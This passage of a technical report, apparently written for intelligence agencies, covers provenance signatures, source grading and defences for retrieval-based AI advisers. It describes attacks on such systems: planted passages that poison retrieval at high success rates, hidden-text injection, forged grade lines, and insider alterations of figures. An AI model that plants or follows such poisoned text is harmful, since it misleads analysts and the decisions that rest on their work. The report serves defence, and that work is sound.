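The agency can add its own signature to the clerk's picture when the picture arrives. The C2PA standard lets a signer add a manifest to an existing file, and NSA and its partners suggest doing this for stored and archived media. The signature shows that nobody has altered the picture since the agency received it, but not what happened to it before then. The assertions in the manifest should leave out anything that identifies the clerk.

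A hostile state, however, can sign whatever it likes. Its defence ministry can buy certified cameras, photograph a staged scene and publish the result with a "trusted" mark. It could also sign with a stolen key or bribe someone who holds a key. Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone has noticed the theft and reported it.

How much confidence a signature deserves depends largely on where the signing takes place. *Signing Right Away* (2025) notes that signing software on an untrusted device can authenticate only the data that reaches it. If an opponent replaces the camera's signal with a fake video, the software signs the fake. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to put the signing inside protected hardware. C2PA now defines security levels for signing products, and the certificate records the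 level. An agency should store the level with the result, since a signature from a well-guarded server deserves more confidence than one from a laptop whose owner controls every program on it.

Even then, the Microsoft team expects nation states to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. This admission is more persuasive because Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has an interest in promoting it. These checks will catch careless forgers and impostors, and will make a capable service work harder. If a picture could influence a decision about the strait, an analyst should assume that X could have given it a valid signature.

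### Running the check inside an agency

The public checker asks users to upload the file, which would show an outside company what the agency is looking at, so an agency should run its own copy of the checker. Looking up a watermark can also reveal this, but C2PA allows the software to extract the identifier locally and send only that to the repository. A manifest may also contain a web address for an external record, and software that opens the address automatically could alert whoever controls the site.

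For networks with no internet connection, NSA and its partners suggest copying in the certificates of prominent publishers, as administrators already do to install software. The network can then check signatures, but it can't learn whether a certificate has been revoked. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the standard permits revocation checks only by a live query to the certificate authority and forbids downloadable revocation lists. An agency could run the full check on a connected computer before transferring the file, then repeat the revocation query there every month and carry the results across. That computer would need to hold only the certificate, not the classified reason for the agency's interest in it.

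The agency's own software can destroy the evidence of where a file came from. NSA and its partners advise organisations to keep metadata unaltered through intake, storage and distribution, and to store originals in read-only form. This matters a great deal for an AI adviser, because its software resizes pictures and cuts documents into passages. A signature on a 40-page PDF covers the whole file, so it can't be used to verify the separate passages in the search index. The agency therefore has to check signatures before converting files, and store the result and a link to the original with every passage. An insider could still edit the extracted text after the check.

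The standard is also least tested on text, according to the 2025 guidance, and Young and colleagues note that credentials work only in text formats that can hold metadata. A signed PDF can keep its record, but a sentence copied from it into a cable loses that record.

### Where the result belongs in an Admiralty grade

A valid signature helps the grader decide which source's letter to use. Suppose the foreign news agency has a B for photographs from X. If the signature shows the launcher picture came from the agency, the grader can use the B. If the same picture arrives unsigned from a new account that merely uses the agency's name, the source is the account, which gets an F until somebody confirms the picture's origin with the agency.

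The photograph is one report from one source, so on its own its number might be a 3. A valid signature never justifies a 1, because the signer can't confirm its own picture. If the satellite company's image shows a similar vehicle at the same bend on Thursday, the number can improve, and it would improve just as much if neither image were signed. A failed check doesn't justify a 5, but it is a reason to look for the original file.

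The database therefore needs a separate field for authenticity. For the launcher, it might read: "Signature valid; signer on C2PA trust list; existed by Thursday 14:10; not revoked when checked on Friday; location field unprotected; scene not verified." The software should build this entry from fixed phrases instead of copying text from the manifest, because a stranger wrote that text and it could contain a prompt injection. "Not checked" and "no credentials" need separate codes, for the same reason that an ungraded report needs a different code from one graded 6.

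The ingredient list can also lower a grade. Suppose three outlets publish images of the launcher that seem to be taken from slightly different angles, and a careless grader counts three sources. If all three manifests list the same original as their parent, the outlets have cropped and tilted one photograph, and the grader should count it once.

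## Screening documents before they enter the search index

Even an index of millions of genuine passages gives little protection against a planted one. The search software ranks passages separately for each question and gives the model only the top few. A planted passage therefore needs to rank highly for just the one question its author cares about, and the model will then read it alongside only a handful of others.

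### Five planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard test sets and chose a wrong answer to each question. They then added five short texts per question, all supporting the wrong answer, to collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, the rate ranged from 88% to 98%.

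In these trials the attacker knew the question in advance and could add texts to the collection, but couldn't read the collection, use the model or examine the search software. The attacker didn't need to know the exact wording, since the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time after the researchers rephrased the questions.

The test results are worse than many agencies would experience because the software retrieved five texts, the same number that the attacker had planted, so the model usually read almost nothing but planted texts. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts, at most five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% to 43% of the questions in one test set.

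The models are also old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this attack on GPT-4o. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 88% to 98% of the time.

An agency is unlikely to notice such an attack from its AI adviser's overall accuracy. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions unrelated to the attack, the planted texts changed none of the answers. Even when the attacker knew the search software in detail, only 0.4% changed.

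### Search settings that change the risk

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 matched pairs of questions in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They compared keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question; embedding search; and graph search, which follows links between related documents.

On average, the attack success rate was about 7 percentage points lower with embedding search than with keyword search, and 14 points lower with graph search. The planted texts shared much of the question's vocabulary, which helps them rank highly in keyword search, so the order of the three methods might differ for another attack. The choice of model mattered even more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer about 17 points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often.

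Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted text reached the model by about 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues, however, found that retrieving more texts helps. Both results are possible because a longer list gives a planted text more chances to appear but also dilutes the planted texts once they are all on it. Dilution outweighs the added chances only when the list is longer than the number of planted texts, and the agency doesn't know that number.

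Adding a second, clean database reduced successful attacks by about 4 points, but planting the text in that database too increased them by 6. The clean database was a copy of the first, so it supplied more copies of true passages but no independent evidence. An allied service's holdings might help more, if they cover the question.

### The intake procedure

Much of the joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 concerns training data, but most of its storage rules suit a search index too. An agency could combine them with its source grades in seven steps:

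1. **Record the origin.** Staff enter who made the document, who passed it on, when it arrived, and the source's grade and descriptor. A document with missing details waits until somebody supplies them.
2. **Hash and sign.** Software computes a hash of the file exactly as it arrived. The intake officer signs the hash, and the software writes both to a log.
3. **Quarantine.** The file goes into a store that the adviser can't search.
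4. **Remove duplicates.** Software groups exact and near copies. The index keeps one, with a list of everyone who carried the others.
5. **Strip hidden text and embedded instructions.** Software removes text that a human reader wouldn't see, and flags passages that seem to address an AI system.
6. **Compare claims with existing holdings.** Software or an analyst looks for names, numbers, dates and places that disagree with documents already in the index.
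7. **Admit with a label.** Every passage carries the document's grades, dates, hash and authenticity result into the index, along with any unresolved conflict from step 6.

The log in step 2 should be append-only, so that people can add entries but can't change or delete them. In a common design, each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain after it. The agencies recommend a signed log of this kind so that no single person or organisation can manipulate the data undetected. Whoever revises a document signs the revision, and the software stores it as a new entry beside the old one. The guidance calls for checking the database's certificate before a training run, and for halting and doing a full audit if the check fails. The same rule makes sense before rebuilding an index.

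An intelligence agency should quarantine suspicious files, keeping them where analysts can study them but the AI adviser can't retrieve them. The guidance advises organisations not to store suspicious data, which is sound for a company cleaning a training set, but an agency that followed it would discard evidence of what an opponent wants it to believe.

Removing exact duplicates is easy but stops very little. When Zou and colleagues deleted every text whose hash matched another's, the attack succeeded just as often, because each planted text had its own wording. The guidance suggests fuzzy matching and clustering to find near copies. Staff should check the origins of two similar reports before merging them, because two agents who saw the same ships may describe them in similar words, and merging their reports would lose the agency's only independent confirmation.

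Software can check for hidden text by extracting a document's words twice, once from the file's data and once from an image of the page as a person would see it. Words that appear only in the file's data are suspect. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) lists an earlier attack that used hidden text to get past document-loading software and succeeded 74.4% of the time.

Instructions in visible text are harder to handle automatically. An intercepted naval order consists largely of instructions, and a filter that deleted them would destroy the intelligence, so the software should flag such passages for a person to read. This step also doesn't catch plain falsehoods, which were generally more effective in Zou and colleagues' tests. Planted texts containing an instruction succeeded 62% to 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% for texts that presented a false claim as fact.

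### Taking a vote among the retrieved passages

Some planted passages will get through intake, so there are also defences that work after the search, when the model is about to answer. One is to have the model answer from each passage separately, so that a planted passage can't affect how it reads the others, and then count the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RobustRAG.

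Suppose an analyst asks whether X's minelayers were at pier 4 or in dry dock on Wednesday. The search returns five passages, some clean ones that support pier 4 and some planted ones that support dry dock.

| Planted passages | Vote, pier 4 to dry dock | Winner | Vote if one clean passage doesn't mention the ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | Pier 4 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | Pier 4 | 2 to 2, a tie |
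| 3 | 2 to 3 | Dry dock | 1 to 3 |

Xiang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the leading answer's margin among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted passages, no planted text can change the result. Three clean votes for pier 4 give a margin of three, which is enough against two planted passages, but two clean votes would not be enough against three. They point out that when planted passages outnumber the useful clean ones, a person who had only the same passages couldn't find the right answer either.

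For free-text answers, the software counts keywords instead of whole answers, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer. With one planted passage among ten, the software was guaranteed to answer about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions correctly. With five planted passages among ten, no correct answers were guaranteed.

Published results for these defences depend heavily on the proportion of retrieved passages that are planted. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which describes a newer method of combining evidence from several passages, uses a default test with one planted passage out of eight. Zou and colleagues' attack could fill all five retrieved passages with planted text. An agency comparing products should ask each supplier how many passages the system retrieved in its tests and how many of them were planted.

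Voting can also make a system worse when nobody is attacking it. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on clean data from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Xiang and colleagues saw little loss on simpler questions, but intelligence questions often require combining passages. For example, the satellite image shows that the minelayers are at pier 4 and the clerk reports that crews loaded mines, but neither passage alone answers "Are there armed minelayers at pier 4?"

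More basically, the majority may be wrong even if no one has tampered with the documents. If four newspapers reprint the ministry's denial and only the clerk reports the loading, the denial wins by four votes to one. The software should count one vote per origin, which it can do only if staff recorded the origins at intake.

### Clustering and checking claims

Clustering can detect passages that are too much alike. According to *SeCon-RAG* (2025), planted texts aimed at the same question often have similar phrasing, so their embeddings form a tight group. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter that sorts the retrieved passages into two groups and removes a group that is suspiciously dense. A lone planted passage doesn't form such a group, so the system leaves it for a second stage, in which the model compares the documents with what it learned in training.

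Genuine reports can form tight groups too, for example when five newspapers reprint one accurate agency story. TrustRAG reduces this problem by also measuring how much wording the passages share. Removing near copies at intake should reduce it further.

Wei and colleagues' own defence, ShieldRAG, checks claims against new evidence. The model first answers from each passage separately. The software then searches again for each candidate answer, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates, and the model discards claims that the new evidence contradicts or doesn't support. Finally, the model combines the remaining claims with information from its training.

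They compared the three approaches using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with five retrieved passages and a mixture of attack methods. These are the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test set. Each pair shows the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's choice.

| Defence | No planted texts (correct) | 1 planted | 3 planted | 5 planted |
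|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 / 22 | 47 / 41 | 30 / 64 |
| Voting (RobustRAG) | 56 | 50 / 15 | 39 / 40 | 29 / 58 |
| Clustering (TrustRAG) | 76 | 78 / 3 | 76 / 7 | 68 / 13 |
| Claim-checking (ShieldRAG) | 87 | 84 / 3 | 85 / 5 | 77 / 5 |

Claim-checking did best, but its designers ran the test. It also remained fairly effective against an attacker who knew the filter's settings. On the harder HotpotQA questions, that attacker's success rate rose from 20% to 27% after up to ten rewrites of the planted texts.

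These scores probably overstate what clustering and claim-checking would do for an intelligence desk. With no documents at all, the same model answered 81% of the Natural Questions correctly, slightly more than it did with clean documents and no defence. Both defences can therefore succeed by relying on what the model learned in training, which would not include where X's minelayers were last Wednesday. When Wei and colleagues removed the step that draws on the model's own knowledge, accuracy with five planted texts fell from 77% to 68%, and successful attacks rose from 5% to 14%.

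### One changed number and an insider's key

A planted document can also be a genuine document with one number changed. Patil found that changing $15,000 to $65,000 in a tax document left a similarity of 0.9998 between the old and new embeddings, where 1 means identical. (In the detailed results, this similarity is for a change from $22,500 to $72,500.) In 174 such alterations, tested with two embedding models, a change of $50,000 moved the embedding no more than a change of $1. Filters set to common thresholds caught almost none of the alterations.

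An embedding mainly records what a passage is about, and the topic stays the same when a number changes. Many embedding models also average over all the fragments of text in a passage. If an alteration affects *t* fragments out of *n*, and *B* is the largest change in any one of them, then:

shift in the embedding ≤ (*t* / *n*) × *B*

Changing two of 200 fragments can therefore move the average by at most 1% of *B*. Patil presents this as a theorem, but it assumes that the other 198 fragments keep the same values. In most current models, each fragment's value depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

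Signatures don't solve the problem either. An employee with a valid key can alter the figure and sign the result, and every signature check will pass. Patil points out that a system that checks only signatures does no better against this insider than one with no defence.

The intake log still helps. Unlike an embedding, a hash changes when a single digit does, so software can detect every revision of an indexed document and show a reviewer the old and new wording side by side. The agency can require a second person to sign before the new version replaces the old one. If the insider writes an entirely new false report, there is no earlier version to compare, but the log shows who signed it, and investigators can then check everything else that person submitted.

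Patil's method extracts each figure along with what it describes, such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars", and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the collection. On 2,742 passages from five US tax publications, it caught all 430 altered figures, while a filter based on embeddings missed 351.

That result comes from *RAGShield*, a preprint by one author, Patil, who tested the method on tax documents and wrote 120 patterns by hand to recognise what each figure refers to. All the altered figures appeared in at least two passages, but only 86 of the 199 distinct claims in the collection did, which leaves 57% with no second passage to check against. Patil looked for false alarms in 100 general-knowledge passages that contained no government figures, so the test doesn't show how often the system would flag a legitimate update. When Patil tried to evade the system,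 43 of 139 attempts succeeded, all because the patterns failed to recognise a figure, such as one written out in words.

### How far claim-checking carries over to intelligence reports

Intelligence reports contain some details in fairly regular formats, such as dates, coordinates, hull numbers, unit names and ship counts. If an insider changed "pier 4" to "pier 14" in a clerk's report, software could detect the conflict with a satellite image. An agency could start by checking these details, since hand-written patterns or simple forms may be enough to capture them.

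The rest is much harder. A tax authority sets the correct value of a deduction and usually changes it once a year, so Patil's system can treat a change in March as suspicious. But ships can move on any night, so each claim about a ship's location needs a time as well as a value. Software shouldn't report a conflict merely because a ship was at pier 4 on Wednesday and at sea on Friday.

Patil counts two official publications as independent even when both take the figure from the same decision. That is reasonable for a deduction, because the decision makes the figure correct. But if two publications repeated the ministry's claim about the dry dock from a single source, that would be circular reporting.

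Ordinary prose causes further problems. A program that extracts only ships and cargo would treat "the ministry denied loading mines" and "the ministry admitted loading mines" as agreeing. Reports also contain hedges, varied spellings of foreign names, and claims about intentions that no table of values can settle. Patil accepts that this kind of check doesn't suit a judgment such as "this policy is effective".

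A language model could replace the hand-written patterns for extracting claims, as Patil suggests for future work. It would handle varied wording better but would make its own mistakes. It would be processing text that nobody has cleared, so engineers should give it no tools and no access to the index. Before relying on it, the agency could have analysts mark the claims in a few hundred old reports, alter one detail in half of them, and count the alterations the model catches and the false alarms it raises on the rest.

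When Patil's system finds a conflict, it blocks the suspect passage and replaces it with one that contains the agreed value. In intelligence work, that could remove a true early warning. The clerk's report should instead go into the index with a note that it contradicts the ministry and that no other source has confirmed the mines. An analyst should see the note the same day.

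## Getting a language model to give weight to source grades

After intake, every passage in the index carries its grades, but these help only if they affect the model's answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models take account of Admiralty codes, for example by relying less on a passage marked "E5". The closest defence work is a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues on whether models notice when a source's credibility changes over time. In a related paper, Chandrasekaran and Zaroukian note that earlier studies found models generally poor at reasoning about records of a source's credibility over time, though the prompts may have led the models to use only the latest entry. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* still lists as an open question how to verify that a model's intelligence summaries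 are traceable to their sources.

The available evidence comes from tests with plainer cues, such as a source's name or past record. Most of these tests used models that suppliers have since replaced, so an agency should treat the numbers below as a guide to what can go wrong and repeat the tests on its own model.

### Which sources models favour by default

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of contradictory claims about invented people, buildings and events. Each claim appeared in a table, first without a source and then under the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, social-media account or private person. They measured how much the names changed the probability each model assigned to each answer. Because the sources were invented, the models couldn't draw on what they had learned about real ones.

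All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one without. They usually ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This order would be harmful in the strait case. X's defence ministry is a government body graded D for ship movements, while the harbour clerk is a private person graded B. A model with these habits will lean towards the ministry's story about the dry dock unless the grades outweigh the ministry's title. Models that read images seem to have similar built-in judgments about real news brands. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which covers only eight outlets, warns that someone could exploit these judgments to launder or suppress content.

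Repetition outweighed a better source. When two identical tables from two social-media accounts contradicted one government table, every model switched to the social-media version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. Two copies from the same account produced a shift of 30 points. When a single table carried both accounts' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept to the government version, so they were responding to repeated text more than to the number of sources.

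Instructing a model to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore its original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a small Gemma 3 model to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In one comparison, this removed 79% of the effect of repetition and kept 72.5% of the original preference. An agency can get much of the same benefit more cheaply by removing near copies at intake.

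The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer contradicted the preference the model had shown when resolving conflicts between sources. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore a poor test of which one it will use.

All 13 models are from 2024 or early 2025 and are now well out of date. They also had to choose an answer without reasoning first, whereas newer advisers normally reason before they answer.

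### Recognising the better source without relying on it

In October 2026, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 mostly newer models on 500 invented scenarios. In the main test two sources disagreed. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports, but only four of the other's. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. In separate requests they asked it to choose between the two claims, then swapped the records and asked again. If A and B are the two claims:

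swap effect = P(chooses B, if B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B, if A's source has it)

A swap effect of 100 points means that the model always followed the better record, and 0 means that the record made no difference. A further test varied whether the reports came from separate original observations or from a single one. These are the results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

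| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |

All six models could tell which source was better, but Qwen3.8 never acted on it and GPT-5.4 rarely did. When nothing else separates two claims, a model should always favor the source with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did. But GPT-6 Sol barely responded to whether the reports had separate origins in this test, although the effect was 42 points in another test that isolated this factor. GPT-5.4 did almost the reverse, responding to separate origins but rarely to the quality of the source. An agency that picks a model only for its attention to grades could end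 up with one that is easily misled by circular reporting, so it needs to test how the model handles both grades and shared origins.

Plain repetition had much less effect on some of these models than on the older ones. Repeating a report changed GPT-5.4's and Grok 4.3's choices by less than 3 points, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 in the opposite direction. Some models also found differences that weren't there. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 recognised only 4% of the time that their records were equal. It might therefore favour one of two sources that are both graded B.

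Engineers can strengthen some models' weak response to information about sources by adding to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested several additions on three Qwen models. Restating the facts about each source raised the swap effect from 1 to 26 points in one 27-billion-weight model and from 5 to 14 in another. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no clear difference. Adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In a 9-billion-weight model, the effect stayed below 1 point with every addition. None of the additions caused errors in scenarios where a trusted record had settled the matter.

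Suppliers have since released newer versions of GPT, Claude and Kimi. Results differ widely between models of similar ability, so it is hard to predict from an older version how a new one will respond to source records.

### Passages that look rigorous

A passage's style can also give it more influence than its source deserves. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models an office message thread in which four sources estimated the same figure. In the key test, one analyst disagreed with the other three, who included a senior colleague and an outside institution. The models mostly followed the other three when the analyst gave only a number, but moved their estimates most of the way towards the analyst's when the analyst also described a plausible method.

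Statistics added further influence, and across all the cases impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. In one case, the analyst claimed to know a percentage to within 0.03 points from a sample of 2,400, which would take a sample in the millions. Every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed this claim on its own. But in the thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the claim only 12% to 29% of the time, and often relied on the analyst anyway.

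Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because telling models to check the statistics also made them rely less on valid ones. Their figures support this for some models but not all. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about the same amount for impossible and valid statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly selective, with its score falling from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones.

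An opponent may therefore overcome a low grade by writing a forged report in the style of a technical assessment. Misleading text can even make a model wrong about facts it otherwise gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 34%. If an agency is confident that a source is worthless on a topic, withholding the source's passages on that topic from the model is safer than labelling them.

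### Before the search, after it, or in the prompt

Engineers can apply a grade at any of three points. If the software filters before the search, a passage from an excluded source can't influence the model, however well written it is. But the answer loses everything the source could have contributed, such as the ministry's denial. Filters therefore suit narrow rules, such as excluding sources graded E on the topic of the question, and the software should show the analyst what it left out.

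The software can instead search everything and then reorder the results, using each source's reliability as a weight:

score = similarity × reliability

Multiplying similarity by reliability gives a score of 0.33 to a passage with a similarity of 0.82 and a reliability of 0.4. A passage with a similarity of 0.74 and a reliability of 0.9 scores 0.67, so it ranks higher. The search has to return more passages than the model will read, so that reordering can change which ones it reads.

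In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this formula on 120 health documents and ten questions in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They chose the weights by judgment, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text. For each question, the software retrieved 15 documents, reordered them and kept the top five.

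| Measure | Similarity only | Similarity × reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five that was relevant | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of the top five that was planted | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The gain in relevance is large, but it may not carry over to other collections. The researchers defined relevance by topic, and the weights contain no information about topic, so the relevant documents in this collection probably happened to come from highly weighted sources. The weights gave only slight protection against planted documents, reducing the average number in the top five from 1.6 to 1.4, even though all ten carried honest labels such as "AI-generated". On two questions, the number rose from one to two. In a further test, planted documents with falsely respectable labels were harder to push down. The researchers measured only which documents were retrieved, not whether a model then gave better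 answers.

Their weights would give X's defence ministry 0.90 for being a government body, so an agency shouldn't weight sources by type. It should base each weight on the source's letter grade for the topic in question.

Even with better weights, multiplication can rank a true warning below an irrelevant passage. Suppose the post about the minelayers sailing on Friday matches the analyst's question almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.95. The account is an unknown source with a weight of 0.35, so the post scores 0.33. A passage from a source weighted 0.9, perhaps a routine notice about harbour fees, outranks it with a similarity of just 0.37. A passage from a source weighted 0.35 must be about 2.6 times as similar to the question to outrank one from a source weighted 0.9.

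The software can limit this damage by reserving one or two places for the closest matches from sources graded F, whatever their scores, and marking their reliability as unknown. It should use the weights only for ranking, because they aren't probabilities. Once someone has found a report, the likelihood-ratio calculation is a better way to judge what it adds.

Finally, the software can leave the passages in their original order and state each grade in the prompt. This keeps every passage available, but it depends entirely on how the model responds, and naming trusted sites in the prompt had little effect in the Icelandic study. The Qwen results suggest giving the model the record on which each letter grade is based, together with a rule. For the clerk, the label might read, "B, usually reliable: 27 of 30 checked reports were right. 2, probably true: may share an origin with the allied report."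 The rule could tell the model to prefer the better checked record when passages conflict, to count reports with a common origin once, and to treat F and 6 as unknown. Without that last instruction, the model could take a bare F for the worst grade, because its training text includes many school reports in which F means a fail.

The software should take the source grade from the database and write it outside the passage. Otherwise an opponent could type "Source grade: A1" at the top of a planted document. Engineers should also remove any such line from the passage.

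An agency can test its labels by copying Zhang and colleagues' method. Engineers take a few hundred pairs of conflicting passages, mark one of each pair B2 and the other E5, and record the model's answers. They then swap the labels and ask again. If the answers stay the same, the labels aren't working. Repeating the test with F6 and E5 would show whether the model treats an unknown source the same as a bad one.

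### Estimating reliability from agreement

Thousands of websites will never get a letter from a human grader. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose estimating their reliability automatically, in work that appeared at the EMNLP 2025 language-processing conference. The software starts with a set of factual questions and works as follows:

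1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Have the model answer each question separately from each source's documents. Discard any answer that the documents don't support, and group answers that mean the same thing.
3. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the one with the highest total as correct.
4. Calculate each source's reliability, *w*, as the share of its answers that match the winners. With *N* sources, its new weight is *N* × *w* − 1.
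5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

With four sources, one that matches the winning answers 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that matches 50% of the time gets 1. The better source outvotes two of the weaker ones but loses to three. A source that matches only 10% of the time gets −0.6, so its support counts against an answer.

When a user asks a real question, the software searches the sources one at a time, starting with the most reliable, until a set number have returned relevant documents. It then takes a weighted vote among them. Because each source is searched separately, an opponent with a single website can't fill all the search results with planted text, which is how Zou and colleagues' attack works.

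Hwang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of general-knowledge questions, using simulated sources of varying reliability. They report that it consistently gave more accurate answers than ordinary retrieval, an equally weighted vote and RobustRAG. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, have long been superseded. That probably matters less here than in the other studies, because the software weighs the sources and the model only has to read each one correctly.

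The method's serious weakness is that it measures agreement, which an opponent can manufacture. Suppose six websites cover ship movements, and X secretly runs four of them. X's four sites all give the same false answers, while the two honest sites agree on the true ones. In the first round, X's sites win every question by four votes to two, so they get a reliability of 100% and a weight of 5, while the honest sites get a reliability of 0% and a weight of −1. From then on, the software counts an honest site's support for a claim as evidence that the claim is false.

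The method would also underrate an accurate source that often reports news first, since other sources disagree with it until they catch up. An agency can reduce both problems by setting the answers to some of the questions from its own evidence, such as satellite images, and by treating sites with a common owner or origin as one source. Even then, the agency should use the estimate only to suggest which sites a person should grade next, and shouldn't enter it in the register as a letter grade.

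### Showing the conflict to the reader

All these methods try to settle disagreements before the analyst sees an answer. The alternative is to find the disagreements and display them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to do this. A model splits an answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

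The method produces two scores. One is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average, over all claims, of this ratio:

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Suppose the adviser writes three claims about the strait from the reports of the clerk, the ministry, the satellite company and the new account:

| Claim | Supports | Contradicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
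| Crews loaded mines onto the ships | Clerk | Ministry | 0.50 |
| The ships were at pier 4 | Clerk, satellite company | Ministry | 0.33 |
| The ships will sail on Friday | New account | None | 0 |

Two of the three claims are in conflict, which gives 0.67, and the average ratio is 0.28. The scores correctly identify the ministry's denial. But the claim about Friday has the worst evidence and still looks the cleanest, because no other source has confirmed or contradicted it. The display therefore needs to show how many independent sources support each claim and what their grades are, as well as any conflict.

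Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 2,293 examples, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers checked 50 of the apparent errors and found that 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the test set.

Detecting conflicts this way works much better than asking a model to mention them. Liu and colleagues had three smaller models write 100 reports each from contradictory documents, and about half the claims in the reports were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered that share only from 51.3% to 50.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the most detailed instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3. The scoring may partly explain these results, because a sentence such as "the clerk reports loading, but the ministry denies it" can score badly if the software splits it into two claims. An intelligence analyst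 would want that sentence, so an agency shouldn't tune its adviser to minimise the share of conflicting claims.

Liu and colleagues also returned the detected conflicts to the model and had it answer again. Accuracy on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The second answer was sometimes worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it.

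The method treats all documents as equally trustworthy. In a small trial, the researchers had a model judge each document's trustworthiness before answering again, and accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Grades could still be useful, since the model had to guess at trustworthiness from web pages, whereas an agency has records. But the small gain suggests leaving the weighing to an analyst who can see the grades.

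Checking an answer with ten claims against five passages takes 50 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues' tests took about ten seconds per example. That delay is acceptable for a question about mines but wasteful for routine summaries. The software could check only the claims that would change a decision, and show the analyst each side's exact words, grades and original source.

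## Separating classified material by level and compartment

Showing an analyst both sides of a conflict is safe only if the analyst is allowed to see both. Governments sort secrets into levels, such as Secret and Top Secret, by how much harm disclosure would do. Within a level, they put some material in compartments open only to people with a specific need to know. An AI adviser that serves thousands of officials has to respect both divisions. It also has to keep untrusted web pages from corrupting advice that rests on secret reports.

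### Why the rules for secrecy and trust conflict

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define a secure military computer mathematically. They define a compromise as access to information by anyone who lacks either the clearance or the need to know. In their model, running programs stand in for users. A program may read a file only if it meets two conditions:

clearance of the program ≥ classification of the file

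compartments of the program ⊇ compartments of the file

The symbol ⊇ means that the program's set of compartments includes every compartment in the file's set. A program with Top Secret clearance therefore can't read a Secret file in a compartment outside its set. Engineers call this rule "no reading up".

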